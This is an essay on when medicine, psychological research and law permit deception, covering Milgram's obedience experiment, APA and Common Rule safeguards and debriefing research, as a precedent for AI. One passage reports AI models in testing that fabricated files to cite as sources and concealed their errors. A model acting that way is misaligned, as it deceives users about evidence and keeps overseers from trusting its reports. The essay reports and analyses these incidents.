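# Permitted deception in medicine, research and law as a precedent for AI

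## What deception, withholding and consent mean, and why professions get exceptions

Deception means intentionally giving someone a false belief, or maintaining one, by words, acts or arrangements. Most people think it wrong in most circumstances, but some professions deceive people, or keep facts from them, as an accepted part of the job. Psychologists hide the purpose of an experiment so that volunteers will behave naturally. Doctors have prescribed placebos (treatments with no active ingredient) to patients who believed they were real drugs, and have given medicines in secret. In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. Lawyers keep their clients' secrets from people who want to know them.

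Professions that are allowed to deceive usually have to meet conditions, and some of those conditions have worked better than others. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems also mislead people, sometimes on a person's instructions and sometimes not. Anyone deciding when, if ever, an AI system may mislead people can start from what the professions have tried.

### Lying, deceiving and withholding

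Philosophers still argue about how to define a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a person lies if they make a statement they believe to be false to someone else and want that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false, and the listener need not believe it. Deception doesn't require a statement, since a person can deceive by packing a suitcase to suggest a trip or by wearing a police uniform as a disguise, but it does require that someone end up with a false belief.

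Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (2007), a guide to the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* (1978), describes a doctor who walks cheerfully into a patient's hospital room. He has seen preliminary findings, and the prognosis is not good. The patient asks whether he has seen the test results. He says no, they will be available tomorrow, and recommends a good night's rest. Fullinwider counts this as deception without a lie, since the final results really are not ready and the false impression comes from the doctor's manner. (The "no" is a close call. A patient who asks about results probably means any results.)

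Suppose the patient believes she has an ulcer, but the preliminary findings point to cancer. If the doctor says "it's an ulcer", he lies. If he smiles and says only that the final report comes tomorrow, he deceives her even though every word is true. Philosophers call this paltering. If she asks nothing and he says nothing, he withholds the findings.

Withholding means not telling someone a fact, and people often do it without misleading anyone. A doctor's silence becomes deception when he intends it to preserve a patient's false belief. For example, she talks about the diet she will follow for the ulcer she thinks she has, and he doesn't correct her because he wants her to have a calm weekend. If she had known that the laboratory was still running tests, and had formed no opinion, the same silence would have left her ignorant but not deceived.

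On the traditional definition, a lie needs a statement, so there are no "lies of omission". Silence rarely counts as a statement, but it did in the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), where a prospective juror committed perjury by failing to raise his hand in answer to questions. State law treats conduct that stands in for words as a statement. Ethics committees, which review research on people before it starts, often treat silence as milder than deception. Under Radford University's *Deception in Research*, for instance, an investigator who gives false information and intentionally misleads people about a key aspect of a study is deceiving them, while one who withholds information about its purpose is making an "incomplete disclosure". That rule is workable for sorting applications, but it would put the doctor's silence about the ulcer in the milder category, although the patient ends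 up with the same belief that a lie would have given her. The philosopher Joseph Ellin's definition, reproduced in the University of Arkansas' *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, is more accurate because it counts deliberate withholding as deception where it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

### Informed consent and the Belmont Report

Deceiving a patient can affect the decisions she has to make as well as hurt her feelings. Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely after learning what matters to the decision. The modern doctrine goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first rule makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and lists deceit, along with force and fraud, among the things that invalidate it. Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science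 Research* (1999), gives what he considers the most concise later definition, by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in which a person receives a thorough disclosure, understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. Deception prevents the first two conditions from being met.

*The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission that Congress created in 1974, gave the duty its lasting form in the United States. The commission named three principles and tied each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and requires informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and securing benefit, and requires systematically weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and requires fair selection of subjects. The commission's example of injustice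 was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment so as not to interrupt the project.

The commission accepted that telling people everything would sometimes ruin a study, and allowed incomplete disclosure if the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling people afterwards, where appropriate. Researchers may never hide a risk to win cooperation, or withhold information merely because disclosing it would be inconvenient. They must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully, so a researcher with a cover story would have to drop it as soon as a volunteer asked the right question. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that now protects people in research that the government funds or conducts, goes further for one class of harmless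 behavioural studies. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) explains that when these studies involve deception, they can skip the usual requirements only if people agree to it in advance.

All of this applies to research, which the commission distinguished from medical practice by its purpose. Practice aims solely to help a particular patient, while research aims to produce knowledge that others can use. So an investigator needs committee review to give sugar pills in a study, but a doctor doesn't need it to give the same pills to her own patient.

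### Three grounds for an exception

Professionals who deceive someone usually defend it by saying that the person agreed to it beforehand, that the person is better off for it, or that other people are.

Agreement looks like the most secure justification for deception. Poker players do not wrong one another by bluffing, because they have all accepted it. The bioethicists Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed a similar arrangement for research, called authorised deception, in which volunteers learn beforehand that the study may mislead them or leave them uninformed, though not how, and then decide whether to join. But a volunteer who does not know the details may not know what she has accepted. The ethicist Sungwoo Um suggests two remedies in *How to Save Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association). One is to state the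 alternatives without saying which is real, as when a trial doctor says that a pill may be the drug or a placebo. The other is to specify what the deception may be about. Poker players, for example, accept deception about the cards in an opponent's hand but not about a card hidden up a sleeve.

Stating the alternatives improves the consent and, on the definitions above, also removes the deception, because a patient who knows that she may be on a placebo holds no false belief about it. (An article from the ethics board of Teachers College, Columbia University, still classes placebo trials as deception, which stretches the word.) Marking out an area in which people may be deceived leaves real deception in place. The objection still partly applies there, because a vaguer warning will lead more people to agree who would have refused had they known.

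Clarke proposes another way to consent without knowing the details. Suppose a researcher tells everything to your Aunt Mabel, who knows you well and has your interests at heart, and she advises you to take part. You can then agree rationally. Clarke calls this indirect consent, and admits that an institution standing in for Aunt Mabel would not know you as she does. He rejects asking for permission afterwards, because that comes too late for anyone who would have said no. He also rejects asking similar people to answer on your behalf, because that takes the choice away from you.

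The claim that deception benefits the person deceived is most closely associated with medicine. In *On Telling Patients the Truth*, Lipkin, a doctor, defends not telling patients everything. He describes a distinguished philosopher who avoided being told that he had cancer. The philosopher had watched his mother die slowly of the disease, and he told Lipkin that he wanted to know the truth unless it was cancer. Several of Lipkin's patients who were physicians also said they would not want to know of a fatal illness.

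According to class notes in Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent*, Bok replies that studies find patients do want to know, and that doctors overestimate the harm of bad news, often because of their own fears. Lipkin's best example also gives his argument too little support. The philosopher had said what he did not want to hear, so the doctor who kept quiet was following an instruction. Without such an instruction, a doctor has to guess what the patient wants to know, and doctors are poor judges of that.

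That last point is the core of Bok's argument about lying in general. Fullinwider explains that people who are tempted to lie easily find good reasons for it, while people who are lied to seldom think the lie was justified. Neither view is reliable. Lying also raises a problem of fairness, because a lie works only when most people tell the truth, so the liar benefits from a practice that others keep up.

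Bok therefore holds that a lie is justified only if a reasonable public that knew about it would accept it. To apply this test, the would-be liar first looks for a truthful alternative, then weighs the good and harm the lie would do, the relationship between the two people, and the effect on trust generally. He then asks how other reasonable people would judge his reasons and, where he can, consults some, including people unlike himself.

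The test works better on practices than on single acts. Researchers can announce that a drug trial hides who gets the placebo and still run it. If a hospital announced that its doctors sometimes passed off sugar pills as medicine, every patient would have a reason to doubt every prescription. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *Lying*, takes up Bok's warning that secret placebo use can also spread from treatment to experiments. The test's weakness is that, as Fullinwider concedes, nobody can consult the public before most lies, so the person who wants to lie usually applies the test alone. An ethics committee is one way to have other people apply it.

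Researchers justify most deceptive studies by appealing to the benefit to other people. Clarke cites a 1982 survey of more than 1,000 articles in four leading social psychology journals, which found deception in 58% of the studies from 1959 to 1979. Researchers argue that the knowledge is worth a little discomfort. Clarke objects that the benefits go mostly to researchers and to science, while the burdens fall almost entirely on the people they deceive.

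Followers of Immanuel Kant have a deeper objection. They hold that a person has a worth that others may not trade off, and must never serve merely as a means to someone else's end. A volunteer who does not know what the experiment is cannot make its purpose his own, so the researcher is using him. A strict Kantian would object however much knowledge the study produced. A moderate one might accept deception for an overwhelming public benefit, but Clarke doubts that any particular deceptive study could show one. Kant also held that a moral rule must be one that everybody could follow, and a committee that approves deception case by case has plainly abandoned that requirement. Even by the ordinary measure of costs and benefits, deciding for people will often go wrong if they are the best judges of their own interests.

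Some defenders answer that society has given researchers an implicit licence to deceive, much as it lets Australian police demand a blood alcohol test against a driver's wishes. Clarke replies that he sees little sign the public ever granted this licence, and that professions with such powers normally train their members to use them. His objections still allow for a licence, but only if the public knows about the power and accepts it, and its holders are trained to use it.

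### The safeguards

Since none of the three grounds is enough by itself, professions surround their exceptions with safeguards. Eight of them recur:

- A necessity test allows deception only if no honest method would achieve the aim.
- Prior review puts the plan before an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB).
- A limit on harm caps the risk, often at "minimal risk", the level of daily life or a routine examination.
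- Consent in advance gives people the chance to refuse before anyone misleads them.
- A time limit fixes the point at which the deception must end.
- Debriefing means telling people afterwards that someone deceived them, how and why, and correcting what they came to believe.
- Someone who holds the truth, and who stands apart from the deceivers, knows the facts throughout and can step in.
- Professional discipline lets a court or licensing body punish members who break the rules.

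### Two ways AI comes into it

People use the phrase "AI deception" for two different things. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) separates fraud and election tampering by human users from systems that escape their operators' control.

Sometimes a person uses an AI system to deceive others. *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, warned residents about criminals who had cloned a real deputy's voice to get money from them. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to an FBI figure in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). The deceiver in these cases is a human with an ordinary motive, who uses the software as people once used forged letters. A psychologist who ran a deceptive experiment through a chatbot would likewise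 be the deceiver, and would still have all of a psychologist's duties.

In the other situation, the AI system misleads the person it serves or withholds something from them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed several incidents from its own testing. One model wrote files and tried to upload them to the internet solely so that it could cite them as sources, according to *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI* (Kitson, 2026). A user who checked such a citation would find what looked like independent evidence. Other models in the disclosure concealed errors, according to *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The nearest human parallel is the doctor at the bedside who misleads a patient relying on his help, though the doctor at least had a reason he could have put to a committee.

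The two situations overlap when a company instructs its own assistant to hide something from customers. The assistant then misleads the person it serves, but the company made the decision and is the one to hold accountable.

When nobody gave an instruction, it is less clear that the word "deception" applies, since the usual definition requires intent. The philosopher Judith Simon would drop that requirement in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA. She argues that false beliefs do the same damage whether or not anyone meant to cause them, and that intent is often impossible to establish. Dropping the requirement also makes it easier to hold developers responsible, much as a practice can violate discrimination law because of its effects, without proof of a motive. She grants that this makes it harder to distinguish deceiving someone from making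 a mistake.

The distinction between error and deception matters when deciding what to permit. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, the error needs correcting, and no one would ask a committee to authorise it. The fabricated source is different, whether or not a model has intentions in the human sense, because the upload had no use except to make an invented source look real. The professions' rules were written for conduct whose purpose is to create a false belief.

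## Milgram's obedience experiment and the rule that research deception must be necessary

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, wanted to know how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone on an authority's orders. He had in mind the Nazi death camps, which could run only because a great many people followed orders. Volunteers who knew what he was studying would probably have behaved differently, so he hid it from them. His experiment is a good test of the rules that psychologists and American ethics committees use today, because it does well on the requirement that deception be necessary and badly on almost all the others.

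### The experiment

For the version described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, who had answered an advertisement or a letter about a study of memory and learning. Each got $4.50 just for turning up. At the laboratory, a biology teacher in a gray technician's coat played a stern experimenter, and an accountant trained for the part played a likeable fellow volunteer. The experimenter said that the study was about the effect of punishment on learning. The volunteer and the accountant then drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so that the accountant would always be the learner.

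The session then went like this:

1. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".
2. The teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. Labels above them went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He got a real 45-volt shock as a sample. The learner never got any.
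3. The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer he had to give a shock, moving up one switch every time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one.
4. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. He pounded again after 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.
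5. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four fixed replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. Almost all the men believed the shocks were real. When asked afterwards how painful the last few had been, they gave an average rating of 13.4 on a 14-point scale.

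Before the experiment, Milgram described it to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how many people in a hundred would go to the end. Their average guess was 1.2.

He also recorded the volunteers' distress. They sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and in three the laughter became an uncontrollable seizure. One, a 46-year-old encyclopedia salesman, convulsed so violently that the experimenter had to stop the session. An observer watched a poised businessman turn within 20 minutes into "a twitching, stuttering wreck", who muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but continued to the last switch. After each session Milgram's team interviewed the volunteer, introduced him to the unharmed learner and tried to calm him down.

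Milgram later ran many variants. Obedience fell to 40% when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner, according to Scientific American.

### Baumrind's objection and Milgram's reply

The best-known criticism came a year later from another psychologist, Diana Baumrind. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, Baumrind (1964) argued that a volunteer has a right to expect some concern for his welfare from the psychologist. She worried most about volunteers losing their dignity, self-esteem and trust in legitimate authority. She also thought that an experimenter's aims seldom conflict with the volunteer's well-being if the experimenter considers it when planning the study.

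The Open University's *The case against Milgram* reports that she also thought the distress was bad enough to justify halting the experiment, and that she objected to Milgram's detached description of it. She accepted that medical research sometimes has to harm people, because doctors may have no other way to test a treatment that could save lives, but she thought social psychology had no such excuse. She also saw few parallels between a Yale laboratory and a death camp, which undercut Milgram's main claim for the importance of his results.

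Milgram replied that he had not set out to cause stress. Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram’s Study*, from a psychology textbook, summarises his argument that it was the unexpected result that disturbed people, and that nobody would have complained about the method if every volunteer had quit at the first sign of the learner's discomfort. He also pointed to a follow-up questionnaire in which 84% of participants said they were glad to have taken part.

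The students' guesses support Milgram on the first point, since they gave him reason to expect that most people would stop early. But in a pilot in which the learner gave no feedback, nearly every teacher went to 450 volts, so he had some warning about obedience, if not about the distress. Once he had watched a few volunteers shake and stammer, the distress was no longer a surprise, yet he continued through dozens of sessions and then the variants. His hypothetical about everyone quitting doesn't help him much either, because a researcher who can't control how people will react is responsible for the risk that they react badly.

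*Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2013) reports that fifty years later Baumrind still objected, among other things, to deceiving participants when asking for their consent. She also criticised Milgram's own staff for obediently continuing to give the orders.

### The current rules

American psychologists work under two sets of rules. One is the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), which binds its members and which licensing boards and universities can also adopt. The other is the Common Rule, which ethics committees apply.

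Standard 8.07 of the APA code deals with deception in three clauses:

- Clause (a) allows deception only if the study's significant expected value (scientific, educational or applied) justifies it, and only if no effective honest procedure is feasible.
- Clause (b) forbids deceiving people about research that the psychologist can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
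- Clause (c) requires psychologists to explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

Clause (a) requires both that the deception be necessary and that the study be worth doing. Clause (b) is an absolute ban that applies whatever the study's scientific value.

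In December 2024 the APA released a draft of a new code, also called *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024). Its Standard 7.06 permits deception only where honest methods cannot achieve the value of the research. The draft drops the word "significant" and the separate judgement that the value is large enough to justify misleading people. Read literally, 7.06 would permit deception in a study of trivial worth if the study needed it, while the current Standard 8.07 would not. An ethics committee would still weigh the study's risks against its benefits, but the clause on deception would no longer require the psychologist to do so.

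The draft is stricter in other ways. "Cannot be achieved" leaves less room than "not feasible" for rejecting an honest method merely because it is expensive. The draft also bans deception where pain or severe distress is "reasonably foreseeable", which covers more than "reasonably expected" because a person can foresee something without expecting it.

The draft has not replaced the current code, so 8.07 remains the standard. The task force revising the code had received more than 2,650 comments and planned to publish another draft after a review ending in late 2025 or early 2026 (Society of Addiction Psychology, 2025). In August 2026 the APA's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, listed a session on the revision but mentioned only the comment period that had closed in March 2025. That autumn the only call on the APA's *Welcome to APA's Portal for Comments* concerned child maltreatment.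 These sources show no later draft or adopted code.

The Common Rule handles most deception without using the word. Section 46.116(f) lets a committee waive consent, or alter what researchers must tell people, and a cover story counts as an alteration. The committee has to find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
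- if they use identifiable private information or biological samples, they could not practicably do the research without the identifiers;
- the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will get any further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Waivers*, guidance from its ethics office, requires the committee to record specifically how a study meets each criterion. It also notes that the regulations make no provision for deception in research above minimal risk. So a committee can't approve deception in a study even slightly above that limit, however much knowledge the study might produce.

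The current version of the rule, published in 2017, also prevents a committee from altering the general duty to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, though it can alter the list of specific facts that researchers must disclose. On a strict reading, a researcher may hide a hypothesis but not something that would make most people refuse.

The same revision created a second route, in section 46.104(d)(3), for what it calls benign behavioral interventions with adults. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game or dividing a small sum of money with a stranger would qualify. Such studies are exempt from ordinary committee review. If a study involves deception,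 participants must agree in advance to take part, after being warned that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it.

This exemption has no necessity test. A researcher who could get the answer honestly may use a cover story anyway, as long as the study is harmless and the participants accepted being misled. (A psychologist would still have to satisfy 8.07.)

### Milgram's study under these rules

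The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded Milgram's work, so the Common Rule would cover it today. He would have a good case that the deception was necessary. An obvious honest method is to describe the situation and ask people what they or others would do. Milgram had tried a version of this with the Yale students, and their predictions were wrong by a factor of more than fifty. If he had told the volunteers that the shocks were fake, they would have had no reason to refuse.

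Milgram could also argue that the study had significant value, though Baumrind would disagree. He would have more trouble with clause (b) of 8.07, which concerns distress. Before the first session, he might persuade a committee that he did not expect any. But researchers now have to report unanticipated problems, so that defence would fail around the time of the first seizure. The draft's word "foreseeable" would weaken it further.

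The Common Rule would stop Milgram sooner, because convulsions in front of a stranger are well beyond minimal risk. His fourth scripted reply, which told volunteers they had no other choice, also contradicts their right to leave. The Open University notes in Milgram's favour that 14 people did leave. But the reply was false and was meant to keep people in the room, and he could hardly remove it, since he was studying pressure from the experimenter. He would not qualify for the exemption either, because the procedure was neither harmless nor free of embarrassment, and nobody had agreed to be misled. His paper describes the interview and the reconciliation but no offer to let participants withdraw their data.

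The case shows that the necessity test is weak on its own. The more strongly people would object to the truth, the easier it is to show that an honest version of the study would fail. A researcher who wants to do something no informed person would agree to can correctly say that he needs to deceive them. That is why the limits on harm and on what a researcher may hide matter so much.

### How committees judge necessity

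"Feasible" and "practicable" are vague, and it matters a lot whether they refer to science or to convenience. In 2013 a federal advisory committee on research protections proposed clearer wording, which HHS, the US health department, published. Under the proposal, a committee reviewing a study would first look for a scientific or ethical reason why the research could not reasonably go ahead without waiving consent, such as that asking for consent would bias the sample or that people would change their behaviour if they knew about the research. Only then could it consider cost, convenience or speed. The proposal would have replaced "practicably" with "reasonably", but the government kept "practicably" when it revised the rules in 2017.

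Even the stricter reading is fairly easy for a psychologist to satisfy on paper. Almost anyone running a behavioural study can claim that people would act differently if they knew its purpose, and the committee mostly has to take the applicant's word, because the applicant knows the methods better. The rules don't require evidence for this claim, but a committee could ask for some, such as a small pilot in which some participants get the cover story and others get the truth. If the two groups behave alike, the deception isn't needed.

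There is little direct evidence on how strict review committees are. The advisory committee thought that they struggled to interpret the waiver criteria and that the wording had discouraged them from using the flexibility they already had, which suggests that some were too cautious. In 1985 the psychologist Stephen Ceci and two colleagues reported an experiment in which they sent invented proposals to 157 university committees. The committees rejected politically sensitive proposals about twice as often as others that treated participants in the same way. This is better evidence about consistency than about strictness, but it is a bad sign for any test that relies on judgement, because the committees were evidently responding to something other than the treatment of participants.

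### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Authorised deception, which Wendler and Miller proposed and the exemption now requires, avoids much of this. Participants decide whether being misled is acceptable, so less depends on a committee's view of the alternatives.

Psychologists have worried that warning volunteers about deception would make them suspicious and ruin the results. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested this in 2010 with a placebo treatment for experimentally induced pain. Some volunteers signed a consent form that included authorised deception, and others signed an ordinary one. The placebo effect was about the same size in both groups, but one study of pain can't show that this is true for all of psychology. Milgram reported that no volunteer suspected the generator was a fake, and that seems unlikely to have been true if the form had mentioned deception.

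If the warning appears only on the forms for deceptive studies, participants can tell which studies to distrust. If universities put it on every form, researchers who are telling the truth have no way to convince anyone that they are.

### The economists' ban

Experimental economists care a great deal about being believed, so they do not lie to participants. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who writes that deception by "acts of commission" is "factually banned" in laboratory economics. Economists may still withhold information from participants. No law imposes the ban, but researchers who break it can expect journals to reject their papers.

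Their reasons are mostly practical. One is that people who suspect a trick behave differently. Collins gives the example of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a group of actors gave obviously wrong answers to see whether the one real participant would go along. Participants who suspected deception were less likely to conform. The other reason is that deception can harm other researchers' work, because a person who learns in a debriefing that the experimenter lied may not believe the next experimenter, even an honest one.

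An ethics committee is badly placed to see how many separately justified deceptions together affect the pool of volunteers, because it looks at one study and asks what will happen to the people in it. Under Standard 8.07, a psychologist likewise asks whether a particular study could be done without deception.

Experiments on whether deceiving participants distorts later studies have given mixed results. In work published in 2008, the economists Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some participants in one experiment, told them so, and invited everyone back for another. Deception changed which people returned and, to a smaller extent, how they behaved. In two experiments published in 2012, the sociologists Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson found that neither experiencing deception in a study nor learning about it indirectly affected the validity of later results.

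Neither finding applies very well to the worst case. Many participants now come from online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where, as Collins points out, some people spend their working day taking part in studies and may read dozens of debriefings. We can infer little about them from the effect of being fooled once in a university laboratory. Economists on these platforms also recruit from the same pool of people as researchers who routinely deceive.

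Under the ban, an economist couldn't have run Milgram's experiment, and some important questions may be impossible to study without deception. But a ban is much easier to enforce than a necessity test, because an editor only has to check whether the instructions were true, not work out what other study the author might have run.

### Experiments with pretend AI

Researchers who study how people work with AI can treat necessity loosely when the risk is low. Collins describes a common practice of using an "AI" that does not exist. In 2021, for instance, Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed participants pictures of meals with advice on which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. The advice supposedly came from an AI that was right 75% of the time, but the researchers had written it themselves so they could control how often it was wrong and in what way.

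That is a real scientific reason, but they might have achieved their aim honestly. They could have said that the advice came from a system built to make mistakes, or chosen examples from a working model to get the mix of errors they wanted. Vivian Lai and colleagues trained an actual model for their 2022 study of content moderation. That took more work, and the wording of 8.07 leaves open whether extra work makes an honest method "not feasible".

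Other studies have used a real model and misdescribed it. In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people rely too heavily on an AI's first suggestion. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and picked practice examples for which that was true. Its accuracy over the test data was 66.5%, and in the part of the experiment that mattered its suggestions were right only 58.3% of the time, because the researchers had deliberately reversed some of them. Collins objects that participants had good reason to trust a model they were told was 85% accurate, especially after seeing examples that supported the claim, so the experiment can't distinguish reasonable trust from bias.

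The economists' rule against false statements gives researchers a reason to look for true statements that mislead. A 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues shows this loophole. To compare trust in algorithms with trust in people, they gave everyone the same advice, an average of earlier participants' guesses. They told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Neither description was false, because averaging is an algorithm. Collins doubts that this avoids deception, and he is right on the definitions used here. Most people who hear that an algorithm estimated how attractive someone would seem to Mike will imagine something more sophisticated than an average.

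Large language models have changed the argument that deception is necessary in this field. In 2021 a small research team might not have been able to build a working AI for an experiment, but today almost anyone can connect one to a web page. Researchers who use a real model give up some control over its mistakes, as Collins concedes. But a committee that accepted a pretend AI in 2021 because the team could not build a real one should not accept that reason now.

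## The suicide-note experiment and how far debriefing undoes a false belief

Most rules that let researchers deceive people also require them to explain the deception afterwards. This requirement is based on the assumption that an explanation returns people to the state they were in before. Three psychologists tested that assumption half a century ago and found little support for it.

### The experiment

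Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The participants thought the task measured their social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenter then gave each of them a score unrelated to their answers. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, a third of the participants were told they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24.

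Next, the experimenter explained that the researchers had fixed the score in advance and assigned it at random, so it meant nothing. The participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still affected how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 60 female high school students and then with 144 female undergraduates. In the second version, some students only watched, and overheard both the false score and the explanation that it was false. These observers, too, kept a mistaken impression of the person they had watched.

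The second version also compared two kinds of debriefing. In an ordinary, or "outcome", debriefing, the experimenter explains that the score was false. In a "process" debriefing, he also explains that people tend to keep believing such scores after learning the truth, and why. Ross and his colleagues reported that substantial false impressions remained after the outcome debriefing, while the process debriefing was generally enough to correct what participants thought of themselves.

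This probably happens because people look for explanations of what they have been told. A student who hears that she got 24 right may remember that her friends bring her their troubles. When the experimenter tells her the score was false, she still has those memories, and they still seem to show that she is perceptive.

All the participants were young women doing a single unfamiliar task, but other research on debriefing has found similar results. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) review this research in *What happens after debriefing?* and conclude that standard debriefings generally fail to remove the effects of a deception completely. Fuller debriefings, such as those that explain how the researchers produced the false feedback, tend to work better, but few researchers use them.

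### False memories a week later

In the first of their own experiments, Greenspan and Loftus showed 373 students a 45-second video in which a thief stole a wallet from a man's bag while a woman in a gray jacket yelled at him. Some of the students then answered questions containing false details, such as one that mentioned "the woman in the red jacket" and another that implied the thief had taken a camera. A research assistant debriefed some of the students in person, and about a week later all the students took another memory test online. Some of the debriefed students still gave the false details.

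In the second experiment with 439 people, the researchers tried a longer debriefing that explained how memory errors happen. When it also named and described the false details, the effect of the misleading questions disappeared. That makes sense, because someone who learns only that some of the questions were misleading can't tell which of her memories to discard.

People may hold on to personal memories more firmly than to trivial ones, such as the color of a stranger's jacket. Greenspan and Loftus describe a 2009 study in which Henry Otgaar and colleagues led elementary school children to believe that they had once choked on candy or been abducted by a UFO. After the debriefing, nearly 40% still strongly endorsed the false memory. In a 2013 experiment, Otgaar's team persuaded participants that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. Of those who developed a false memory, more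 than half gave it up after the debriefing, and another 38% stopped believing in the ride but could still picture it. Only one person still both believed in the ride and remembered it.

Debriefing also shows how many people would rather not have taken part. In the video experiment, nine students withdrew their consent after hearing the explanation. That is only about 2%, but they could not have made that choice before the researchers misled them.

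### What Milgram's volunteers heard

Milgram's published account of his obedience experiments describes a friendly reconciliation between each volunteer and the unharmed learner. His research assistant, Alan Elms, remembers what the volunteers heard at that point. According to Elms (2009), in *Obedience Lite*, the staff told most of them that the labels on the shock generator were meant for small animals, and that the learner had received much milder shocks than his behavior suggested. So most volunteers exchanged one false belief for a less upsetting one. Milgram had many more sessions to run, and he did not want future volunteers to hear the truth from earlier ones. (The APA's current rule still lets researchers wait until they have finished collecting data.)

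*Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) summarises what the writer Gina Perry found in four years of work on Milgram's papers at Yale. About 600 people, roughly three-quarters of the participants, left the laboratory believing they had shocked a man. Most learned the full story only from a report Milgram mailed in July 1962, almost a year after the experiments began.

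Even the milder story did not reach or convince everyone. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, recounts that one participant checked the death notices in the New Haven newspaper, and that another had nightmares because he feared he had killed the man in the chair. Brannigan also notes that Perry's evidence was limited, since she had recordings of only 140 of the 780 sessions, and only 32 former participants had attended the follow-up meetings with a psychiatrist. Perry also found that only about half the participants had fully believed in the shocks, so some of the 600 had probably guessed at least part of the truth. But Elms, who worked on the first four versions of the experiment, confirms the main point, that most people did not hear straight away that the shocks were fake.

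This weakens Milgram's follow-up survey as evidence. In it, 84% of participants said they were glad to have taken part, and Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* puts the share who were sorry or very sorry at 1.3%. But The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* notes that Milgram mailed the questionnaire together with the report that explained the deception and why it was necessary. People therefore answered just after reading the researcher's own justification, and many had just learned that they had never hurt anyone, so some of their gladness may have been relief. The survey also can't show what the months of waiting were like.

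### Mood and trust

Milgram's experiment was an extreme case, and milder deceptions seem to do little harm. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* (Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson, 2013) tested the effects of misleading instructions, false feedback and an experimenter who behaved unprofessionally. Only the unprofessional behaviour damaged participants' mood or their trust in psychologists. The researchers concluded that ethics committees should reconsider how risky they think deception is, and pay more attention to how investigators are trained and supervised.

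Debriefing may not relieve the hurt a deception causes, even when people accept the explanation. In her dissertation, the psychologist Stefanie Miketta used a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players, who were not real, left the participant out. Participants felt worse afterwards, and even the supposedly most effective kind of debriefing did not change that. The effects lasted for several hours.

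Debriefing was harder with Milgram's obedient volunteers, because what they had learned about themselves was true. In a prompt and honest debriefing, they would have found out that the learner was fine, but also had it confirmed that they had been willing to keep shocking a man who had gone silent.

### Studies that skip the explanation

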